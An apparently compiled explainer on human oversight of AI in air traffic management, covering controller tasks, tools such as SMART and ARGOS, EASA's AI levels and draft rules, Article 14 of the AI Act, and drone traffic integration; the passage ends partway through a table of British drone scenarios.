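# Human oversight of AI in air traffic management: what is required, and how AI controllers are tested

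## Air traffic control, and where AI enters it

Air traffic control (ATC) keeps aircraft apart and moving by giving them instructions. Its basic unit is the sector, a block of airspace for which one controller or a small team is responsible. An airliner crosses several sectors between take-off and landing. Tower controllers manage traffic on the runways and the ground, while area controllers handle aircraft as they climb, cruise and descend between airports. Air traffic management (ATM) includes ATC, traffic flow planning and airspace management. A separate, largely automated service called UTM handles most low-altitude drones.

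Air traffic control for airliners is still largely manual. Controllers have radar, flight data, forecasts of each aircraft's path and alarms for when two aircraft get too close, but they work out for themselves what to tell each pilot.

### One flight through a sector

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the controller's task with two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666. Both could be flying through Medway, the fictional sector in which the UK air navigation provider NATS trains new controllers, with BAW123 due to enter at 20,000 feet and leave at 30,000.

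The Medway controller chooses those levels jointly with neighbouring sectors. They agree in advance where one sector will transfer the aircraft to the other, and at what level. Controllers call this coordination, and every aircraft needs it when it enters a sector and when it leaves.

Now suppose AEU666 is cruising at 26,000 feet on a track that crosses BAW123's. The controller has to spot the conflict early, using the radar and the flight strips. These strips, which are paper in the training college and electronic in many centres, record what each aircraft is doing and what instructions it has. Often two people share this work. A planning controller looks ahead, while a tactical controller talks to the aircraft and is normally much busier, according to AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007).

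The controller has two ordinary ways to resolve the conflict. One is to stop BAW123's climb at 25,000 feet, a thousand feet below the other aircraft, and let it go higher after they have passed. The other is to turn AEU666 so that it passes behind, which adds a few miles to its route but lets BAW123 keep climbing. The controller gives either decision to the pilot as a clearance (an instruction or permission, such as a heading or a level), usually by voice over the radio. The pilot reads it back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Readback catches mishearing but doesn't protect against a bad decision, because a pilot can repeat a dangerous clearance perfectly.

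When BAW123 is clear of other traffic and on course for its agreed level, the controller tells the crew to change to the next sector's frequency. After this handover, that sector's controller gives the instructions.

### The minimum, and ensuring it

The separation minimum is the smallest permitted distance between aircraft. In the training airspace, two aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

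Carvell and colleagues explain that, besides keeping aircraft outside the minimum, trainees learn to give clearances that keep them apart even if no further instruction follows, which controllers call ensuring separation. For example, the Medway controller might let BAW123 climb straight through 26,000 feet, having judged that it will cross eight miles ahead of AEU666. If that judgement is right, the aircraft stay outside the minimum. But the plan depends on the wind, the rate of climb and how promptly the pilot responds, and if any of these differs from what the controller expected, somebody may have to step in. If the controller instead stops the climb at 25,000 feet, the aircraft will pass safely regardless of these factors, even if the radio then fails, provided both crews hold their levels.

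So a simulator log that shows no breach is weak evidence of good controlling. It cannot distinguish a safe plan from a lucky one.

### Separating aircraft and managing flows

Controllers who separate aircraft work on individual flights minutes ahead, while traffic managers estimate hours or days ahead how many aircraft will want to use a sector or runway at a given time and whether it can handle them. Traffic managers can then change departure times and routes. US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave CBS News the example of software that finds a scheduling conflict 45 days ahead and moves some flights by five or ten minutes (*Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*).

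Mistakes in the two jobs carry different risks. A poor flow plan causes delay or sends a controller more aircraft than is comfortable, but the controller can still prevent a collision. After a poor clearance, there is much less left to prevent one. The distinction matters for AI because news reports tend to use "AI air traffic control" for any system involved in either job.

### Four kinds of tool

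| Kind of tool | What it produces | What people do with it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and alerting | A forecast path, or a warning of a possible conflict | The controller finds a solution and gives the clearance | Medium-term conflict detection; Aimee |
| Flow planning | Proposed changes to routes and times | Traffic managers accept or refuse them | SMART |
| Suggested resolutions | Clearances that would solve a conflict | The controller accepts, changes or rejects them | ARGOS in complex traffic (planned) |
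| Agents that choose clearances | The clearance itself | A person approves it, monitors it or takes no part | ARGOS in basic traffic (planned); research agents in simulators |

Prediction and alerting is the oldest of these and does not need AI. Medium-term conflict detection, which looks for conflicts well before they become urgent, was tested for two years at Malmö, Rome and Maastricht before 2007. AIN reported that it moved some of the workload from the tactical controller to the planner, so even a tool that makes no decisions can change how controllers divide the work in a sector. Aimee, a more recent tool that NATS has tested at Heathrow, does use AI. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes how Aimee monitors the airfield through panoramic cameras, checks, for example, whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway, and alerts the controller to possible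 conflicts. The controller decides what to do, though the magazine raises the possibility that Aimee might "someday" decide for itself.

### SMART: advice to traffic managers

The largest deployment of 2026 is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a flow-planning tool of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. SMART addresses mismatched planning between airlines and the FAA. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the two often plan from different data and on different timelines, and may discover clashes between their plans only when an aircraft is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air.

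*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes software that combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict congestion. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated throughout.

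The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around the three main Washington-area airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, which makes SMART, replied in an interview that KUNR carried as *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He said that SMART serves traffic managers and leaves separation to controllers, so it is not AI for air traffic control, and that "the machine never makes a decision".

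Buckendorf is right about what the tool is. But Beyer had also called it unproven, and saying that a person decides does not answer that criticism. A traffic manager cannot easily check a forecast built from 200 data streams by hand, and whether the manager would notice a bad one needs to be tested. Mike O'Donnell, a former FAA official, made much the same point in the Associated Press report that WTVF carried as *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. He said there has to be some way to verify the information the system gives people.

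Little evidence on this has been published. The FAA reports that SMART helped reroute 180 flights after the September launch, or fewer than four a day, and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure efficiency, which is reasonable because the FAA did not intend the tool as a safety measure, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. They do not show how often staff rejected a recommendation, or whether they were right to.

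More than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en route centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch, and Ryan found no answer to the questions about testing and training in its announcement. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union had said in September that it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing SMART.

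Three days after the expansion, a communications failure stopped flights across the country. Officials and SMART's maker denied any link between the system and the failure. Duffy said a project to replace old copper wiring had overloaded the network, as Boston 25 News reported in *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*.

Throughout the year, the US government repeatedly said that AI would not replace controllers. Asked in April whether he would have AI manage the airspace in a controller's place, Duffy told CBS News "hell no". At the September launch he said, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America." According to the FAA, quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, and local managers are free to decline its suggestions. These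 statements set out a policy on who decides, but they don't specify how much a person must know, or how much time they must have, to make a real decision.

### ARGOS, and whether any system makes the controller's decision

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automates the controller's decision. They said existing tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. The closest system they found was ARGOS, a prototype at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which is run by the European organisation Eurocontrol. They noted that ARGOS was not yet in operation and that it finds solutions using heuristics (practical hand-written rules) rather than the latest AI techniques.

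Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes ARGOS as a future system that will show the controller a set of conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself. *Advanced Automation in ATC at Eurocontrol Maastricht UAC*, a slide deck by Hendrickx, the centre's head of ATM development, explains the engineering more clearly. ARGOS must keep traffic conflict-free, with a margin that grows with the look-ahead time, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 at one minute and 8 at eight minutes. Within that limit, it tries to send each aircraft direct to its exit point, climb it as early as possible and bring it down as late as possible. Machine learning has a supporting role, in models that estimate speeds and rates of climb from data such as aircraft type, operator and temperature.

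Clearances would go to the aircraft by data link, and the ground system would then check what the aircraft sends back, such as its selected altitude. Like a readback, this check confirms that the aircraft received the instruction, but not that the instruction was a good one.

The deck also describes two routes to automation. The first automates more and more functions for all traffic, and Hendrickx argues that it inevitably leads to a stage where operators monitor highly automated decisions in a system designed without enough regard for their needs. Maastricht chose the second, which is to automate basic situations completely, give controllers decision support in complex ones, and widen the basic category over time. This is a reasonable way to avoid reducing controllers to monitors. However, the centre may not intend controllers to watch basic situations at all, because the deck describes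 full automation as supervised "by the system itself and a few system engineers". Whether a controller watches a given situation would then depend on how ARGOS separates basic situations from the rest, and the deck lists this function among the more advanced requirements.

The January claim still seems to hold as of mid-November 2026. SMART has gone nationwide since then, but it does not choose clearances. The Associated Press report in WTVF mentions that Eurocontrol has a system in testing, but does not name it. The system may be ARGOS, or something closer to SMART, to which the report compares it. Either way, a system in testing is not yet in operation. The wider statement that no tool anywhere suggests a solution is sweeping, though Eurocontrol also describes current aids as limited to detecting conflicts.

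### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if it acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. SMART clearly has humans in the loop, because several people stand between a recommendation and any change to a flight, and they usually have enough time to think. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a finer scale of AI levels.

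The difference is hard to maintain in separation work because there is so little time. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the 5-mile separation minimum in 20 seconds. A system that waits for approval may wait too long, and a person who is only monitoring has to notice the problem, understand it and act in the time left.

*Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, a research proposal, changes the controller's role as time runs out. Controllers may hand a detected conflict to the system. When the time to a loss of separation falls below a threshold, the system may send its solution to the aircraft without the controller's approval. The same software can therefore have a human in the loop for one conflict and not for the next. A specification that describes the product only as "human in the loop" would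 miss the most urgent conflicts, which the system may resolve on its own.

### Two meanings of human-in-the-loop testing

People use "human-in-the-loop" even more loosely when they describe tests. Carvell and colleagues in Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, The Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, call their test a human-in-the-loop evaluation, but the AI agent controls the simulated traffic alone. An instructor watches each of three half-hour runs and writes a graded report, and a certified assessor then weighs the reports together. Nobody approves the agent's clearances or steps in when one is poor. "Expert-assessed test" is a plainer name, because the humans only assess the agent and give comments that the developers use to revise it.

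Others mean a team trial, a simulation in which a controller works with the AI, accepting or overruling its proposals, while researchers measure how the two perform together.

A good result when the agent is tested alone does not carry over to a team trial with a controller, or vice versa. An agent might satisfy every instructor on its own and still be hard to supervise, for example because it issues clearances too fast for a controller to follow its reasoning. A mediocre agent might look fine in a team trial because an alert controller repairs its mistakes, and the traffic record would not show the extra effort. An expert-assessed test gives evidence about the agent's competence, but it does not measure whether a controller would catch the agent's errors in time, since no controller is supervising it.

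## What the rules require of human oversight

Europe's most detailed rules on human oversight of AI in aviation are still a draft, published in November 2025 by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. By September 2026 EASA had not finalised the text, and a second draft that would apply it to air traffic control had not appeared. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024 but applies to aviation only through aviation's own regulations. The UK relies on principles, and the US decides case by case.

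Existing European and British law requires controllers to hold licences and providers to assess the safety of any change to their systems before using it, whether or not the change involves AI. But these rules were written with human controllers in mind and don't set out how a controller should supervise an AI agent.

For now, anyone specifying human oversight must therefore work largely from drafts and guidance. Their main point is that the person overseeing the system needs a workable role. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". For EASA, a workable role includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery.

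### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work and authority with the person using them. Level 0 systems gather or analyse information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems help a person who still decides and acts. Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, people intervene little in real time, or not at all.

Levels 1 to 3 each have two parts. In Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), guidance for companies seeking approval, EASA distinguished the levels mainly by how much authority the person keeps. The person has full authority up to Level 2A, partial authority at 2B, and limited authority or none at Level 3. The air traffic examples below apply these definitions but are not EASA rulings.

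| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override | Air traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Controller | Controller | Controller, by ignoring the information | Aimee alerts a tower controller to a possible conflict on the runway |
| 1B, assistance | Controller, helped by the AI's options | Controller | Controller, by rejecting the options | ARGOS proposes solutions in complex traffic |
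| 2A, cooperation | AI, within a task the controller has given it | AI | Controller, for every decision | An agent issues routine level changes while a controller watches |
| 2B, collaboration | AI and controller, each for part of the work | Both | Controller, for part of the work | A controller and an agent share a busy sector and pass conflicts between them as workload changes |
| 3A, advanced automation with a safeguard | AI | AI | A person, to a limited extent | An agent runs a quiet night sector and calls a remote controller if it meets a problem |
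| 3B, advanced automation without supervision | AI | AI | Nobody in real time | An agent runs a sector with no controller assigned to it |

The distinction between levels 2A and 2B is the hardest to apply. In cooperation (2A), the system carries out tasks assigned to it in advance. In collaboration (2B), the person and the system work on the same problem and can reassign tasks as they go, so each needs information about the other's interpretation of the problem and planned actions. This makes the interface much harder to design, and a controller may find it harder to say afterwards whether a person or the system made a particular decision.

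A level describes how a system is used, so one product may have several levels. ARGOS would be at Level 1B when it proposes solutions to a controller, and closer to Level 3 when it handles basic traffic, which it may do without a controller watching. A specification should therefore state the level for each situation.

The label can also be wrong in practice. Suppose an agent sends a clearance every ten seconds and the controller needs fifteen to check one. The system is labelled Level 2 because the controller supervises it and may override everything, but at least a third of the clearances go out unchecked. EASA suggests that regulators ask, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Here it is not, so the provider would have to slow the agent down, give it less to do, or admit that the system is Level 3.

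### The 2025 proposal and what should follow it

EASA published its draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments.

The proposal consists of "detailed specifications", which are technical standards that EASA issues itself. They bind a provider only when a regulation or an approval requires them. The second proposal is meant to supply that requirement, and will adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* described the first proposal as only the first step of the rulemaking task, and EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026. On 10 September, when EASA's rulemaking manager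 for AI was due to give an update in Cologne, AVweb reported that the second proposal was still to come. Slides by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place the rulemaking in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027, so a delay into 2027 would still fall within that phase.

The second proposal matters more for air traffic control than the first. EASA's terms of reference for the task list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on air traffic management and air navigation services (2017/373), ground equipment (2023/1769), controller licensing and U-space. Until those amendments exist, the rules that a control centre works under contain no provision applying the general framework.

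The first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and is about data-driven AI, meaning systems that learn from examples. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone-regulation site, lists four exclusions:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that go on learning while in use
- hybrid AI, which mixes techniques, where the safety impact is high
- AI verification tools without independent human checks

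The summary is a secondary source, so anyone drafting a contract should take the wording from the NPA. If the summary is accurate, the first proposal would apply only to data-driven AI, such as a neural network, even though a rule-based agent could leave a controller with the same supervisory job. A buyer who cares about oversight should ask for the same evidence in both cases.

For systems within its scope, the proposal would require a risk assessment (specification DS.AI.130). Developers would rate each hazard from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no impact, and estimate how likely it is. The lowest likelihood, "extremely improbable", means less than once in a billion operating hours. Together, these two ratings set an assurance level from AL2 to AL6, which determines how much evidence the developer must supply. 120magl gives the example of an automated taxiing system with an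 H3 hazard and assurance level AL3.

Developers cannot demonstrate a figure that low by watching controllers supervise an agent, because one sector would have to run day and night for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. They have to base their case on several independent protections, and the controller's vigilance is likely to be one of the least certain.

The specification on human-centred design (DS.AI.170) relates most closely to oversight. According to 120magl's summary, the system must explain its output to the user, support a shared picture of the situation, and allow tasks to move between person and machine while helping to manage errors. The site gives the example of an assistant that suggests conflict resolutions, explains its reasoning clearly and lets the controller override it instantly. This example may be the site's own, so it is weak evidence that the NPA requires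 instant override.

EASA's earlier guidance is more precise about explanation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes a definition that requires the information to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right level of detail and timing. EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and auditors from operational explanations for pilots and controllers. For a controller, timing may matter most. A full account of why the agent chose a heading doesn't help if it takes fifteen seconds to read and the aircraft will lose separation in twenty. A short label such as "stop climb: crossing traffic" may be more useful for oversight, and the full account can be kept for investigators.

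The same guidance calls for recording data to monitor whether the system is being used safely, to assess safety continuously, and to investigate accidents and incidents. This is separate from the controller's own monitoring. A controller can see a bad clearance, but probably won't notice that the agent has become slightly worse over six months at predicting how fast a new aircraft type climbs, so somebody has to look for that in the records.

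Issue 02 of the concept paper is the better guide on loss of skill, because in it EASA asks applicants to assess whether users will lose skills and to counter that risk through training. 120magl's summary of the NPA has no equivalent. A controller who rarely issues level changes by hand may be slow to do so when the agent fails, so a specifier should require this assessment and training whether or not the final rules do. Waller's slides treat over-reliance on AI as a human factors issue, which is sensible because it makes over-reliance something to design against and test for.

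### What Issue 03 adds

EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) said that Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes over many attempts, and researchers often use it to build agents for simulated traffic. Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and logic. Earlier issues of the paper, which is the closest thing to a rulebook for air traffic agents, covered neither method.

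Before the extension to symbolic AI, EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) noted that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based systems. Such a system is easier to check because people can read its rules. It isn't necessarily easier for a controller to supervise, because hundreds of readable rules can still combine to produce a clearance that nobody expected.

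EASA's guidance now covers Level 3 operations, in which the person is "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". But Issue 03 is still proposed guidance, and EASA calls it a "vector of exploration". It does not permit running a sector without a controller, and the NPA leaves out Level 3.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

EASA wrote the NPA in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2). One of these requirements is Article 14, on human oversight. Its stated aim is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

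Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking
- interpret its output correctly
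- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The Article requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a controller on the loop can satisfy it in principle. It is stricter in some ways than an approval rule, because it depends on what the person is able to do. A controller who clicks "accept" on every proposal without reading it would satisfy an approval rule but wouldn't be overseeing the system.

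The last two abilities work differently in air traffic. A controller can reject a clearance before it goes out. Once the crew has read it back and begun to climb, the controller cannot simply reverse it and can only issue another clearance, which works only if there is enough room. The point at which the controller sees the agent's decision therefore matters as much as having an override button.

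Stopping an agent safely is harder still, because aircraft keep flying after it stops, whereas a factory robot is usually safe once it stops. Suppose the agent has cleared BAW123 to climb through AEU666's level and plans to turn AEU666 two minutes later. If the controller stops the agent in between, AEU666 won't turn unless the controller knows about the plan and takes it over. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on the clearances already in force. An agent that ensures separation, in the sense that trainees learn, rather than relying on its own later corrections can stop at almost any moment and leave the traffic safe for a while.

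### How the Act reaches a control room

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to air traffic agents only indirectly, through the EU's separate aviation law. That law is built on Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, known as the Basic Regulation, which Article 108 of the AI Act amends. Under the amendment, when the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take into account the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Article 14. EASA expected this arrangement while the Act was still a proposal, and named airworthiness, air traffic management and uncrewed aircraft as the areas it would affect.

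The Commission has to reflect Article 14 in an aviation regulation, and EASA supplies specifications that show how to comply. A provider has no requirement to meet until both steps are complete. EASA describes the NPA as support for AI in the areas that Article 108 identifies, and as a framework that could later extend to other areas.

The phrase "take into account" lets the Commission adapt Article 14 to aviation. For example, it could replace the stop button with a duty to hand traffic back to a human controller in an orderly way, which would suit air traffic better. But no version of Article 14 can be enforced against air navigation providers until the aviation rules change.

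A second gap is that Article 108 refers to the Act's requirements for the system, in Section 2, but not to the duty in Section 3, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For controllers, competence will have to come from the aviation rules on licensing and training. Those rules currently certify that a person can control traffic, which is a different skill from supervising software that does.

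In 2026 the EU also changed the Act's timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Neither date determines when a control centre's oversight duties begin, because those depend on the aviation rules, but the delay may ease the pressure on EASA to finish them. The European Commission proposed in 2025 that the Omnibus amend the Basic Regulation as well as the AI Act, so a specifier who relies on Article 108 should check the current Basic Regulation.

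### The UK, the United States and ICAO

The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates NATS, so neither the AI Act nor EASA's new proposals would govern an agent in British airspace. This applies to Project Bluebird, which uses a British training standard in its tests and whose agents would first work in British sectors. EASA's levels still provide useful terms in the UK, but they are not legally binding.

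The CAA's approach to AI follows five principles that the UK government set out for all regulators in 2023: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. They overlap considerably with EASA's themes. They do not specify how quickly a controller must be able to override an agent, or what share of its errors the controller must catch, so a provider has to propose its own measures and persuade the CAA that they are good enough.

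The consultation site of Britain's CAA also carries EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for aircraft. A special condition is an extra requirement that a regulator attaches to a project when existing rules do not cover a new technology. This one requires the applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in EASA's guidance. Guidance can therefore become binding on one applicant years before a general rule exists. An air traffic provider can learn from this mechanism but cannot rely on the document, because it covers aircraft airworthiness.

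The FAA starts from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, call the European approach "top-down, standards-first" and the American one "bottom-up, applications-first". Under its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA uses existing processes where it can and settles new questions with each applicant in an "issue paper".

The main example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruise level to pilots. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial. It sits at design assurance level D, the second lowest of five, because it only makes recommendations and the pilot always decides. Collins gave the FAA an account of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would show compliance. This is a sound way to learn how to certify a neural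 network, but it shows almost nothing about how to supervise an air traffic agent, which becomes hard when the system acts before anyone has agreed.

Two of the seven principles in the FAA's roadmap bear on human oversight. In one, the FAA warns against treating AI as a person and places accountability with the people who design and develop the system. EASA leaves open who is responsible for a decision under advanced automation and tells authorities to ask. A controller who has to take responsibility for an AI agent's clearances would have good reason to prefer the FAA's position. In the other principle, the FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which changes in use, and says it will begin with the fixed kind. EASA takes a similar approach, and its proposal excludes systems that learn in use.

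According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's roadmap is about certifying aircraft systems. In air traffic control, the FAA is both regulator and operator. Its assurances about human control of SMART are weaker than a rule, because the next administrator can change them and nobody has to show that the agency is following them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets standards that states write into their own law. EASA submitted its 2026 paper to an ICAO regional meeting of civil aviation heads in Kuala Lumpur, but the paper presents EASA's approach and creates no ICAO standard. EASA asked the meeting to note its work and said it did not want other countries to copy one model unchanged. For an authority without AI rules of its own, the most useful part of the paper is a set of questions for applicants about what decisions the system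 may influence, what it should not be used for, whether the tests include abnormal and rare conditions, and how anyone will detect declining performance after deployment.

### Classifying an agent that changes levels

An AI agent in the Medway sector might, for example, issue routine level changes. It would choose when each aircraft should climb or descend towards its agreed exit level and send the clearance by data link. A human controller would watch, be able to override any clearance, and handle all headings and conflicts.

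The agent is at Level 2A. It is above Level 1 because it decides and acts, and below Level 3 because a controller is present and can intervene in real time. Within Level 2, it is 2A because its task is fixed in advance and the controller keeps authority over every decision.

The classification depends on how "routine" is defined. If the provider defines it by conditions the controller can see, such as no other aircraft predicted within 10 miles and 3,000 feet of the planned path, the controller knows what the agent will and won't do. If the agent determines what counts as routine, it sets the limits of its own role, which strengthens the case for 2B. If the agent works too fast for the controller to check, the system is effectively Level 3 and falls outside the NPA.

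The exclusion of catastrophic failures raises a harder problem because, read literally, it would remove this modest agent from the proposal. A wrong level change can put two airliners on a collision course. A developer would answer that they would collide only if the controller's check, the ground-based conflict alert and the onboard collision avoidance system also failed.

That argument may be right, but it makes the controller's vigilance part of the case for the system's classification, so the developer has to show how reliable that vigilance is. It would be circular to assume that the controller will catch the agent's errors because supervising it is the controller's job. The alerts need scrutiny too, because if the controller and the conflict alert both depend on the same wrong track data, they are not independent protections.

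How much evidence is enough is still an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the override button exists and that controllers have attended a course. The central question for this agent is whether a controller who has watched two hundred correct level changes will notice when the next one is wrong, and only an experiment can answer it. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors a supervisor must catch, so the provider has to choose a figure and defend it.

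The table lists the agent's duties, assuming it works in EU airspace and counts as Level 2A. "Indirect" means the AI Act is in force but applies to air traffic only through aviation rules that the EU has not yet written.

| Duty | Source | Legal force, autumn 2026 | Evidence that would show it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a licensed controller in charge of the sector | EU licensing rules | Binding | Valid licences, and a written statement of who answers for the agent's clearances |
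| Assess the safety of the change before using it | Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Binding | An assessment that states how far it relies on the controller catching errors |
| Define when the agent may act | EASA's questions for applicants | Guidance | A definition of "routine" that controllers can apply, with tests just inside and just outside it |
| Let the controller understand the agent's limits and detect anomalies | AI Act, Article 14 | Indirect | Simulations in which controllers predict what the agent will do and recognise when it goes wrong |
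| Explain decisions in time to be useful | NPA 2025-07, DS.AI.170; EASA concept paper | Proposed; guidance | Measured time to read and understand an explanation, compared with the time available |
| Counter automation bias | AI Act, Article 14 | Indirect | The share of planted errors that controllers catch before aircraft lose separation, including late in a quiet shift |
| Let the controller override any clearance | AI Act, Article 14; EASA's 2026 paper | Indirect; guidance | Time from a wrong clearance to an effective correction, measured at the highest traffic the agent may handle |
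| Stop in a safe state | AI Act, Article 14 | Indirect | Trials that stop the agent at random moments and check that aircraft stay separated while the controller takes over |
| Monitor and record performance in use | NPA 2025-07, DS.AI.130; EASA concept paper | Proposed; guidance | Complete logs, set limits for declining performance, and a named person who can withdraw the agent |
| Preserve the controller's skills | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Regular assessed sessions in which controllers work the sector without the agent |

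## Keeping controllers in charge where airliners and drones share airspace

An agent issuing level changes in the Medway sector would belong to the same provider as the controller supervising it. Around an airport with drone deliveries, however, private companies run the software that plans the drones' routes, while the tower controller talks to airliners and helicopters that may need the same few hundred feet of airspace. The controller has to protect those aircraft from drones whose operators never contact the tower by radio.

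### What "unified" means

ATM depends on controllers talking to pilots and to controllers in other sectors. In UTM, which the EU calls U-space, computers do most of the coordination by exchanging data. The CAA's *UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Concept of Operations* (2026) describes how a drone flight would work in Britain. The operator files a plan giving the drone's position and height over time. A UTM service provider checks the plan against airspace restrictions and other drones' plans, then approves it, proposes changes or rejects it. During the flight, the provider's software compares the drone's position with the plan and warns the operator if it strays.

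In busier airspace, the provider may add a "traffic separation service", which tells drones to turn, climb, descend or change speed. The software would then do a controller's job, so it would be an AI agent in the broad sense, whatever technique it uses. The company Skypuzzler is developing what it calls a "digital air traffic controller" for this work, according to Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale*.

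"Unified" has no single legal definition. García González, a manager at CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, writes of a "unified sky vision" that joins ATM with air taxis and other new aircraft, largely through shared data and flexible airspace. In its *UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Policy Concept* (2026), the CAA treats UTM as a separate system connected to ATM and expects the two to merge later. ICAO already describes UTM as "a specific aspect of ATM". A contract for "unified traffic management" should therefore define the term, which could mean anything from a data feed to one system under one authority.

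The FAA's Common Automation Platform is a different project, which would replace ERAM, the system American controllers use for aircraft en route, and STARS, the one they use around airports, with a single platform. The FAA (2025) asked industry for proposals in November 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks industry input on common automation platform* (2025) also describes the aim as unifying en route and terminal automation. RTX is offering its AutoTrac product for the job, according to Flying's *RTX Seeks Larger Role in FAA's $12.5B ATC Overhaul*. Replacing the two systems doesn't necessarily merge ATM with UTM or settle who may move a drone.

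### Who separates whom in the British proposals

Britain mostly confines drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight to airspace closed to other aircraft, except in places where other aircraft rarely go, such as close to structures. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, wants routine drone flights in shared airspace by 2027. Its *Concept of Operations* (2026) for future air traffic management explains that closed airspace has worked for trials but keeps other users out and does not scale.

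Its UTM proposals transfer work to software in stages. Three of the scenarios set out who is responsible for separation.

| CAA scenario | Who keeps drones apart | Who separates crewed aircraft | Controllers' wider role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FI1: regular drone flights in controlled airspace, with high drone density ruled out | UTM providers, by checking plans before flight | Controllers | Authority over integrated operations |
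| FI2: medium to high drone density in controlled airspace, after 2028 | UTM providers, including by instructions in flight | Controllers | Active supervision |
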